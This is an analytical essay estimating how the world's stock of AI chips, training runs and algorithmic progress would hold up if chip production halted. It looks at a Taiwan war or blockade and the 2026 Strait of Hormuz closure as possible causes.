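An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model, and 16 would leave some room for users' text. At 16 chips per copy, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could in principle hold a million copies. If 99% of them were lost, the rest could still hold ten thousand. The real number would depend on each chip's memory rather than its speed, but ten thousand is far more than the one copy needed to keep the model running.

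Training the next frontier model would take far more chips than running an existing one. Leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips in early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At a plausible training rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a single H100 would need roughly 40,000 years to complete that run. The 16 chips that run the trillion-parameter model would need about 2,500 years, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about five months.

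Large training runs are also harder to keep going. At Meta's annual fault rate of 9%, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day, and each could interrupt the whole run until someone isolated or replaced the chip. A 16-chip system would have one or two faults a year. A training run needs its chips at the same site, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run anywhere with power.

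The surviving chips could repeat an old training run long after production stopped. Losing 99% of the stock would still leave 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in three months if somebody could gather them in one place. But repeating old runs would not advance AI, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. All 16 million H100-equivalents working together for a year could do about 400 times as much computation as the Grok 4 run. At fivefold growth, training would reach that limit in under four years, or in a little over two if developers could use only a tenth of the stock. Training runs would therefore stop growing within a few years, before many chips had failed.

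Researchers could keep using the compute they had, and better algorithms might still produce better models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes this point about a slowdown in spending, and predicts no sudden stop in progress. Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years for chips in frontier training (range 2.3 to 4.5) comes from a time when developers had newer chips to move to. Without replacements, they would have to choose between using the old chips for training and using them to serve paying customers, who would bring in money immediately.

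### The 2025 thought experiment about a world without new processors

LaurieWired, a Google researcher and reverse engineer, asked on X on 12 May 2025 what would happen if humanity forgot how to make CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The scenario begins on "Zero Tape-out Day", or Z-Day, after which nobody manufactures another silicon design. (Tape-out is when designers send a finished chip layout to the fab.) In TechSpot's account, prices soar and cloud capacity stalls in the first year, while the most advanced chips slowly begin to degrade. A black market follows, on which server processors cost more than gold. After thirty years, computing resembles that of the 1970s or 1980s. The internet is gone, and people carry data around on drives. A wealthy few use iMacs from around 2000, while everyone else uses old Game Boys and Commodore 64s.

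Chips degrade through electromigration, in which current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's tiny wires until a wire breaks or touches another. Newer chips have thinner wires, so LaurieWired expects them to fail first, and older chips with thicker wires, such as the Motorola 68000 of 1979, to last for thousands of years.

The first year of this timeline is believable. Without new chips, cloud capacity could not grow, and demand would push up prices. In 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI, even though supply was growing quickly.

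It is harder to get from these failure rates to a world with only vintage machines after thirty years. Starting from 16 million H100-equivalents, annual losses of 10% would leave about 680,000 after thirty years. Losses of 28%, the most pessimistic rate in the table, would leave about 840, each much faster than a 1980s supercomputer. For only vintage machines to remain, failure rates would have to rise steeply with age. Electromigration could cause that, and the Titan data can't rule it out, because Titan's chips were older, had thicker wires and ran for only seven years. But electromigration needs current, so owners could switch off some of their chips and store them. A few thousand stored AI chips could run hundreds of copies of a large model decades later, if their memory, boards and power supplies still worked.

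The claim that a 68000 processor would last for thousands of years is only about wear inside the chip. A complete computer also needs capacitors, solder joints, a screen and a power supply, most of which would fail far sooner.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the graphics of the game Doom, replied the next day that he had tried the same thought experiment. He thinks much more of the world than people imagine could run on old hardware if programmers prioritized efficiency, and that the high price of computing would push them to do so. For instance, they could replace slow collections of small online services with single programs written for the machine. He also expected innovative products to become much rarer without cheap computing. His reply fits the difference between training AI and using it quite well, since it would be easier to keep existing services running than to develop new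 ones.

LaurieWired assumes a permanent halt as a premise and doesn't predict one. The least realistic part of the scenario is that nobody restarts production in thirty years. Engineers took only about two decades to get from the first integrated circuits to the 68000, and they didn't know in advance that it would work. The halt also covers more than AI chips. Factories, power grids and vehicles all depend on ordinary processors, so AI might lose its electricity before its chips wore out.

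### Faster ways to lose working chips

The stock model counts chips that could work. The compute people can use is K(t) times the share of chips that have power and cooling, times the share of those that their owners devote to AI models. Either share can fall much faster than chips break.

Loss of electricity is the most immediate risk. If the 16 million H100-equivalents were all actual H100s, drawing 700 watts each, they would use 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI says that a data centre's total demand is roughly twice that of its chips, which brings the estimate to about 22 gigawatts. That is more than twenty times the average demand of San Diego, though the estimate is somewhat too high because newer chips do more per watt. Losing half of that supply would shut down as much hardware at once as six or seven years of failures at 10% a year, although operators would reduce the loss of compute by switching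 off their least efficient chips first. Because a few dozen large sites hold so much of the world's AI compute, a regional blackout could disable a noticeable share of it without damaging the chips.

Staff are nearly as important. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 16 million chips would have about 4,000 faults a day worldwide. A technician with a spare part can easily fix most of them, but without technicians they would accumulate, and a leaking coolant pipe or failed pump can stop a whole rack. A data centre whose workers had fled or stopped getting paid could shut down within weeks even if it still had power.

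Network failures would disrupt training and remote use more than local use. A hospital or university with its own servers and a copy of an open-weight model could use it without the internet. Customers using a closed model hosted on another continent would lose access when their connection failed, even if the model was still running.

Competition for the remaining chips could speed or slow the loss of frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, smaller models and recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about equally between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. If owners gave up less valuable uses, the share of compute going to frontier models could more than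 double, which would offset at least one half-life of wear.

Demand for AI output already seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, and if chip production stopped, supply would at best stay flat. The scarce chips would go to those who could outbid the public or requisition data centres, such as armies, banks and governments. Ordinary users might then lose access to the best models even while nearly all existing chips still worked.

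## Whether capability could keep rising without new chips

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, such as new model designs, cleaner training data and more efficient code. If it continued after the last chip delivery, AI could keep improving on a fixed or even shrinking stock of chips. But researchers have made this progress while their compute was growing several-fold a year, and some of the progress may depend on that growth.

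### How researchers measure better methods

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a fixed level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, better methods could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. This measure leaves out abilities that older methods could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute, so total progress may have been much greater than 44-fold.

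For language models, researchers mostly fit statistical models to published results. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It analysed hundreds of models and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It measures how much capability rises with training compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, and attributes the rest of the rise at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the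 range runs from a factor of 1, meaning no improvement in methods, to 50. The individual Llama families give factors of 4, 5 and 20.

The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16× a year, and its author expects about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress probably overstates how fast the frontier could advance with fixed compute, because later developers can train on the output of stronger models and may tune their own to well-known tests. It is more useful for estimating how much compute people would need to rebuild today's best model if they lost it.

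Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is called algorithmic progress might come from better data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of it almost tenfold.

### Effective compute on a shrinking stock

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and efficiency grows by a factor of a, then effective compute after t years is

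E(t) = E₀[(1 − f)a]ᵗ

With 10% of chips failing and efficiency tripling, effective compute grows by 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 times a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute if 10% of chips fail each year | If 28% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.99 times a year | 0.79 times a year |
| 1.5 times | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 times | 5.4 | 4.3 |

If 10% of chips failed each year, an efficiency gain of 11% a year would offset the loss. Progress would still be much slower than before the halt. Training compute was then growing about fivefold a year, so with the same threefold efficiency gain, effective compute was growing about fifteenfold.

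Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so capability would slow less sharply. Frontier models have gained 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and better methods alone would add about 0.30 a year. Multiplying a training run's compute by some factor adds 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor. If runs shrank by 10% a year, the annual gain would be 0.297 + 0.168 × ln(0.9), or about 0.28 units, which is about half the old pace. Losing 99% of compute at once would set capability back by 0.77 units, which better methods would recover in 2.6 years. These are central values, and the gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Training runs could also keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the surviving chips.

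Older forecasts of AI progress after a hardware slowdown offer little help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected better hardware and methods to keep AI advancing, but not to make up fully for slower growth in compute. That forecast remains untested because compute kept growing quickly. The magazine Asterisk described a scenario in which slow memory would delay GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

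### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that methods improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing components one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate effects.

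When they trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It reached 29-fold at a harder target and, by extrapolation, about 350-fold at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. Together these two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study left this kind of effect out of its main model as negligible.

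If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs, and that progress would end when the runs stopped growing. They warn that limits on chip supply could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation.

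*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, ties progress to compute even more tightly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, often 50%. The paper assumes that this horizon grows in proportion to the growth rate of compute. The formula is meant for forecasting a slowdown, and applying it to a halt would be a stretch. Taken literally, it predicts no progress when compute stops growing and shorter horizons when the stock of compute shrinks, although existing models would not get worse.

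An extreme version of the objection appears in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, let capability be

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms then help only until A equals T. Beyond that point capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become.

Cunningham and colleagues also make the good counterargument that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Some evidence suggests this can work. Although GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

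If no new chips were made, developers would still have a very large stock of existing ones. They would also keep the gains they had already made, and a new design as important as the Transformer could bring a large improvement on existing clusters. Such designs are rare, so progress might come in jumps several years apart. Some smaller gains would run out. For example, Asterisk reported that chips spend at best 30–75% of a training run calculating, so perfect scheduling could speed up training by at most a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

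### Experiments need chips too

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Whether a lack of new chips would halt progress depends partly on whether more thinking could replace some of these experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is near 0, extra labour hardly helps. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted research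 compute directly, but −0.10, which is effectively zero, when they counted the number of experiments a firm could run on models close in size to its best one.

The second result is weak evidence for a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data. They have only 27 observations and treat both results with caution. A halt would also remove one source of pressure on research compute, because experiments would no longer have to grow to match larger frontier models.

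*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half could have been developed with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with no more than eight H100s. If 99% of the chips running at the end of 2025 were lost, the rest could still equip 20,000 teams with eight H100-equivalents each.

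This is the best evidence that research could continue, but a count of innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major new design. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has also doubled each year. If that continued while the stock of chips stayed fixed, a project that used 1% of a laboratory's chips today would need all of them in less than seven years.

### AI researchers on a fixed number of chips

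AI systems already do some AI research, and they could in principle make up for a shortage of human ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with the number of chips and human researchers held constant. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, while more efficient AI lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI already does. In this model, progress accelerates by itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

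Efficiency gains can sustain themselves if doubling all past research effort at least doubles the research work that AI can do on the same chips. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings, just above the threshold of one, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In the others it continued but kept slowing, because each new idea took more effort than the last. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high for a world without new chips.

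Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful about current systems. They roughly calculate that progress would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research 15% more productive. Reports from Anthropic's staff, which are probably too optimistic, imply about 9%, although the figure seems to be rising. In a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

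AI systems that do research run on the same chips that experiments need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With a fixed stock of chips, every further increase would leave less compute for experiments, training or service to customers.

### AI 2027 without Taiwan's chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race to superhuman AI between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. A LessWrong forum post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, reruns the race with Taiwan's chip industry destroyed in March or November 2026. The March date has passed without an invasion, but the rerun is still a rare attempt to quantify such a loss.

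OpenBrain's compute initially grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of five. When the invasion comes, OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5, while the flow of new chips to American companies falls to one-eighteenth of its previous level. The rate of progress is proportional to compute in one version and to the square root of compute in the other, where four times as many chips only double the speed. AI keeps advancing in both versions, and the post is mainly about how soon China catches up. In the proportional version with a November invasion, the two companies have done equal amounts of computation after 41 months, in October 2028 (the post mistakenly gives December).

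Several assumptions are too generous. In the text, both countries are limited to domestic chips, but the code cuts only the American supply, and DeepCent keeps growing fivefold a year. OpenBrain's chip deliveries also resume their old growth rate immediately after the cut. Including those it takes over from rivals, its deliveries return to their pre-invasion level in about 20 months, whereas a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. Chips also never fail, but this matters little over such a short period.

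Correcting the American supply would hardly change the result. Even if OpenBrain received no new chips after November 2026, it would reach the same total computation only about four months later, because most of its computation comes from the chips it took from rivals. The more serious problem is that the code measures progress by adding up the computation done each month, or its square root. That total rises as long as a single chip keeps running. The rerun therefore assumes that AI can advance on old chips, so it is not evidence that AI would.

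### Progress in a setback and in a collapse

In a setback, the laboratories and their staff survive, so capability would probably keep rising, but at perhaps half the old speed or less. Suppose chip production stopped for four years and 10% of chips failed each year. Effective compute would grow 53-fold if efficiency tripled each year, but only 3.3-fold if efficiency rose 50% a year. Without the halt, it would have grown about 50,000-fold at the earlier rates. Once new chips arrived, developers could apply what they had learned during the halt to much larger runs, so they would recover part of the lost progress quickly.

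The laboratories would still need money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors, rather than customers, fund most of the laboratories' spending. Investors who had expected rapid growth might leave, though companies with working chips could charge much more for their services.

If a collapse destroyed only the chip industry, researchers could keep finding better methods for years, but they would have fewer chips for experiments each year and would run out of easy ideas.

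If the laboratories closed as well, efficiency would stop rising and effective compute would fall at least as fast as the chips failed, possibly faster, because some training methods exist only in company files and in the heads of the people who use them. Open-weight models would preserve much of the capability, but their weights do not contain instructions for training a successor. Current AI agents could not yet replace the researchers.

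## Losing the chip supply through war or blockade

A conflict over Taiwan is the most specific threat to the supply of new AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of them there. Estimates of the damage range from a setback to something close to a collapse. In the mildest, other chipmakers would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the most severe, world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s and stay there for perhaps 15 years. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 also provides some evidence of how the AI industry copes when a war cuts off its supplies.

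### Why chip factories are a weak point

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay mostly from the early 2010s, the writer Gwern asked whether governments could delay the simulation of human brains on computers by restricting chip factories. That depended on how concentrated the industry was. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and the rising price drove companies out. Twenty manufacturers could make chips of the older 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make the 22- and 20-nanometre chips that were new in 2012. Gwern expected the concentration to last because factories make better, cheaper chips as they gain experience and volume, so small scattered factories can't compete. Production of AI chips has since become even more concentrated.

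Gwern argues that the chip industry's sixty years of steady improvement took place in good conditions, since no major war reached the main chipmaking countries and governments subsidised chip research throughout. The record is therefore weak evidence that the industry would be robust in worse conditions.

Gwern thought a state with a modern military could do lasting harm, but that terrorist groups were too weak and disorganised. Even if a group damaged fabs in one country and its neighbours, Gwern expected a delay of years rather than decades, because companies would rebuild elsewhere and expand their remaining fabs. However, Gwern made this forecast when several companies were close to the leading edge.

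Past accidents also suggest that a disruption would last years at most. In 1993 an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant wiped out at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. The average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, although chipmakers identified plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut at one Japanese plant reduced the world's flash memory supply for that quarter by about 16%.

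The floods in Thailand in October 2011 are a closer parallel to losing a whole region. They struck the centre of an industry that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and shipments took until September 2012 to recover. Prices took longer to recover. The storage company Backblaze paid 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and up to 6 cents afterwards, and didn't get back to 4 cents until September 2013. Prices didn't catch up with their old trend once production resumed, even though research had continued in the meantime. Gwern's price forecasts proved too optimistic despite assuming no such catch-up. Mergers had left only three manufacturers, which probably also weakened the pressure to cut prices. If AI chips followed the same pattern, deliveries would recover well before the industry returned to its old rate of improvement.

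### What a blockade or a war would remove

Bloomberg Economics modelled five possible futures for Taiwan in February 2026, including a blockade and a war. In the blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft stop Taiwan's trade. In the war, the United States defends Taiwan and stops trading with China, China halts exports of its own chips, and fighting disrupts ports from Japan to South-East Asia. The estimates are for the first year:

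| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other goods that contain chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |

Bloomberg Economics considers both scenarios unlikely for now. It also expects either to end sooner than the full year it modelled, and considers a few months plausible for a war. But it modelled output as falling only in proportion to the supply of chips. If every factory that needs chips had to stop, a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP.

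These averages cover phones, computers and cars as well as data centres. According to Bloomberg Economics, Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory). This figure is well below TSMC's 90% share of advanced chips, probably because it measures capacity and includes factories, such as Intel's, that mainly make their owner's designs. AI companies would at first lose much more than 62% of their new chips, because they rely so heavily on TSMC. But they could outbid phone makers for the remaining 38% of capacity.

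If a tenth of the stock fails each year, one-sixth of recent deliveries would be enough to hold working compute steady. In the war scenario, a quarter of advanced electronics deliveries would continue. If AI chips did no worse, working compute would still grow slightly, but they would probably do worse at first. Huawei's factories already supply 6% of AI chips, so if they kept running, factories elsewhere would have to supply only about another 11% of recent deliveries to hold working compute steady.

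A blockade would do the least lasting damage, provided the fabs survived it. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks, after which production lines worldwide would slow. Once the blockade ended, idle fabs could need months to resume exports. Taiwan's electricity supply might fail even before the chips ran out. The island imports 97% of its energy, according to Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026), and keeps only about 11 days of natural gas in reserve.

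A war could destroy the fabs. Taiwan is so densely built up that many military targets are near important factories, and Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to fabs may be unavoidable. Even an undamaged fab would need power, imported materials and engineers willing to come to work. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason consider it plausible that Taiwan would disable its own equipment as a last resort, to keep an invader from using it.

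### Twenty months or fifteen years

The pessimistic forecast comes from a 2022 discussion between the podcast host Jordan Schneider and his guests Eric Breckenfeld, who led technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association at the time, and Hassan Khan, who had a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Schneider wrote that if a war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and world production would meanwhile fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

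According to Breckenfeld, if Taiwan lost power, companies would start building fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea, which would take a few years at best. The new fabs might then have poor yields, meaning too few of their chips would work. TSMC's engineers are unusually good at raising yields, but their methods are secret, and in the worst case nobody else could consult them. Other companies would have to relearn the methods, which Breckenfeld said would put the industry "a decade behind, at least".

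*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the LessWrong forum that argues for including a possible war in AI forecasts, gives the mild estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post attributes this estimate to an unnamed report and calls the 15-year forecast more apocalyptic. It doesn't explain whether catching up means matching TSMC's technology or its output. Matching its output is much harder, because a rival could make a chip as good as TSMC's and still take years to build enough factories.

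Other estimates are in between. The SIA calculated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take three years and $350 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023) describes replacing Taiwanese chips as nearly impossible, even over several years.

Breckenfeld was working for the SIA when he predicted a delay of at least ten years, a year after the association itself had estimated three. The two estimates are compatible if the SIA's covers only building new capacity and Breckenfeld's also accounts for losing the people who know how to run it. Both would also change with how much of Taiwan's wider industry was lost along with TSMC and how much capacity other countries already had.

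### Taiwan's suppliers and engineers

The pessimistic case depends heavily on Taiwan's role in supplying materials, parts and packaging to factories in other countries. If a war removed only Taiwan's fabs, 38% of cutting-edge capacity and 69% of less advanced capacity would remain, according to Bloomberg Economics' figures. World production could then hardly fall to the level of the early 2000s unless factories elsewhere also stopped because they had lost those supplies.

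Nvidia and AMD depend on Taiwan to a worrying extent. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system uses 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. AMD's rival system, Helios, relies on several Taiwanese packaging and assembly companies. But companies that use Taiwanese suppliers may have alternatives. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Japanese and South Korean firms could replace Taiwan's substrates, the boards on which finished chips sit, though trade disruption might limit how much they could produce. Several Taiwanese materials suppliers have been setting up plants in Arizona. Finding new suppliers would probably take months for some parts and years for others, but it is hard to see why it would take 15 years.

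Losing the engineers would be more serious. Breckenfeld argued that Taiwan's value lies in its workforce, which would take a generation to replace. Yadav and Reason write that the chip machines might not run properly for even a day without somebody managing them. They consider an evacuation of key staff unlikely, because somebody would have to identify the people who cannot be replaced, and those people would have to agree to go.

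*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that after a war, China would have great difficulty getting the engineers who stayed to cooperate or recreating the workforce, so everybody would lose access to Taiwan's chip production.

However, not all of the expertise is in Taiwan. ASML and other equipment makers have teams working beside TSMC's fabs, and Khan expected many of their foreign staff to leave and take their knowledge to other countries, where it would help factories, although not immediately. TSMC's staff in Arizona can now make advanced chips, whereas in 2022 the company was still building its first fab there. Samsung and Intel also have thousands of experienced engineers. The companies trying to replace TSMC would therefore be a few years behind it rather than beginners.

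### Capacity outside Taiwan in late 2026

TSMC's Arizona factory makes advanced chips, but it couldn't yet replace the Taiwanese supply chain on its own. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from early 2026, notes that only a portion of chips come from Arizona and that TSMC has to send them back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. In a blockade, the factory could keep making processors, but nobody could turn them into finished AI chips until packaging plants elsewhere took over.

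Chipmaking capacity is growing slowly. TSMC raised its capital spending by 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and significantly more in 2028 and 2029. Much of that spending is in Taiwan. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* mentions estimates that TSMC's American investments might move only 15% of production to the United States by 2030.

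President Trump expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese factories in America will make a meaningful difference soon enough, because shortages of labour and water limit their expansion. The Stimson Center expects American fabs to supplement Taiwan's production rather than replace it in the foreseeable future. These judgements concern normal commercial conditions, but a government facing an emergency could pay to speed up construction.

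Progress in building fabs outside Taiwan is already large enough to matter. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that a loss of Taiwanese chips would prevent or delay the production of 1.9 million German cars in 2026 but about 1 million in 2030, because more advanced fabs will be open in the United States and Europe. If Arizona made 15% of TSMC's AI chips by 2030 and another plant could package them, its output would almost replace the AI chips that failed each year, assuming that 10% of the stock failed annually and that the ratio of stock to deliveries was the same as today's.

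Samsung and Intel are the other main possibilities. TechSpot argues that Intel has the equipment and knowledge to make leading-edge chips but can't yet do so profitably. That weakness would matter less if TSMC were gone, since customers would pay much more and governments would probably cover any losses. According to Stratechery, Nvidia and other designers avoid Samsung and Intel because it takes years to get a chip working on a new manufacturing process, and the result might be worse. As long as TSMC is available, few customers want to take that risk, so its rivals don't get the orders that would justify expanding.

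A war would remove the reason to wait, but designers would still need time to adapt their chips, so 20 months looks optimistic for anything near full production. The SIA's three years seems more realistic if Samsung and Intel survive undamaged. Money would be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2021. The SIA's $350 billion is more than six years of TSMC's current capital spending, but only about half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. But construction costs have risen since 2021, and a financial crash could reduce those companies' budgets just as they needed the fabs.

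AI developers could also use less advanced chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a frontier model on older kinds of chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, or possibly less than 10 times. That would slow AI considerably, but countries with older factories could still make some useful AI hardware. China is already preparing to do without Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad.

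South Korea may be the most vulnerable alternative. Samsung and SK Hynix make 80% of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so damage to Korean industry could also delay production in Arizona. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut South Korea's GDP by 23%, mostly through chip shortages and disrupted shipping. *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) reports a more extreme view, that a war would cripple South Korea's chipmakers and leave China as the world's largest producer.

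### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Qatar's huge gas plant at Ras Laffan halted production on 2 March after drone strikes, and further attacks that month did lasting damage. Chipmakers depended on several materials from the region, even though the strait is thousands of kilometres from any leading fab.

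Helium was the most obvious problem. Fabs use it to cool wafers and as an inert gas. Qatar extracted about a third of the world's supply from natural gas, and provided most of South Korea's and Taiwan's helium. Taiwan also bought more than a third of its liquefied natural gas from the Middle East, and it gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas.

Sulphur and bromine attracted less attention. Chipmakers use sulphur for cleaning and etching, and about half of the sulphur traded by sea passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Bromine helps to etch patterns into wafers, and South Korea imports virtually all of its supply from Israel. The danger was that fighting would interrupt production or transport in Israel, since bromine from the Dead Sea doesn't have to pass through Hormuz.

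*How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, a March Financial Times column in The Straits Times, warned that if the closure continued, chipmakers would compete for dwindling supplies, chip prices would rise, and production could eventually "seize up". It reported that South Korean chipmakers had about six months of helium and that Taiwan had secured just over half of the LNG it needed for May. Marko Papic, chief strategist at BCA Research, predicted a severe blow to chip production unless the strait reopened within a month. Investors were also worried, and South Korean shares had their worst four-day fall since 2008.

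Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) was more optimistic. It predicted that the war probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months, mainly because chipmakers could afford to outbid everybody else. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its power bill was only about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue. If power prices rose tenfold, the bill would reach about 30% of revenue, which is still less than TSMC's operating profit of over 50%. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen only about 70% by early April.

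The same reasoning applied to helium. Chipmakers use 24% of the world's supply, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. If the world lost a third of its helium, the rest would still be nearly three times what chipmakers need, as long as hospitals, laboratories and other users went short first. Epoch AI was less confident about the logistics and warned that a much wider war could invalidate its forecast.

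Running an Nvidia H100 for a year costs about $1,000 in electricity at American prices, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000, so Epoch AI didn't expect existing data centres to close. But it thought higher energy costs could stop some planned sites in Europe and Asia. In the Gulf, Iran had attacked ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Oracle, and had threatened a huge AI site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the most important direct risk, but estimated it at tens of billions of dollars a year, when total AI investment might soon exceed $1 trillion.

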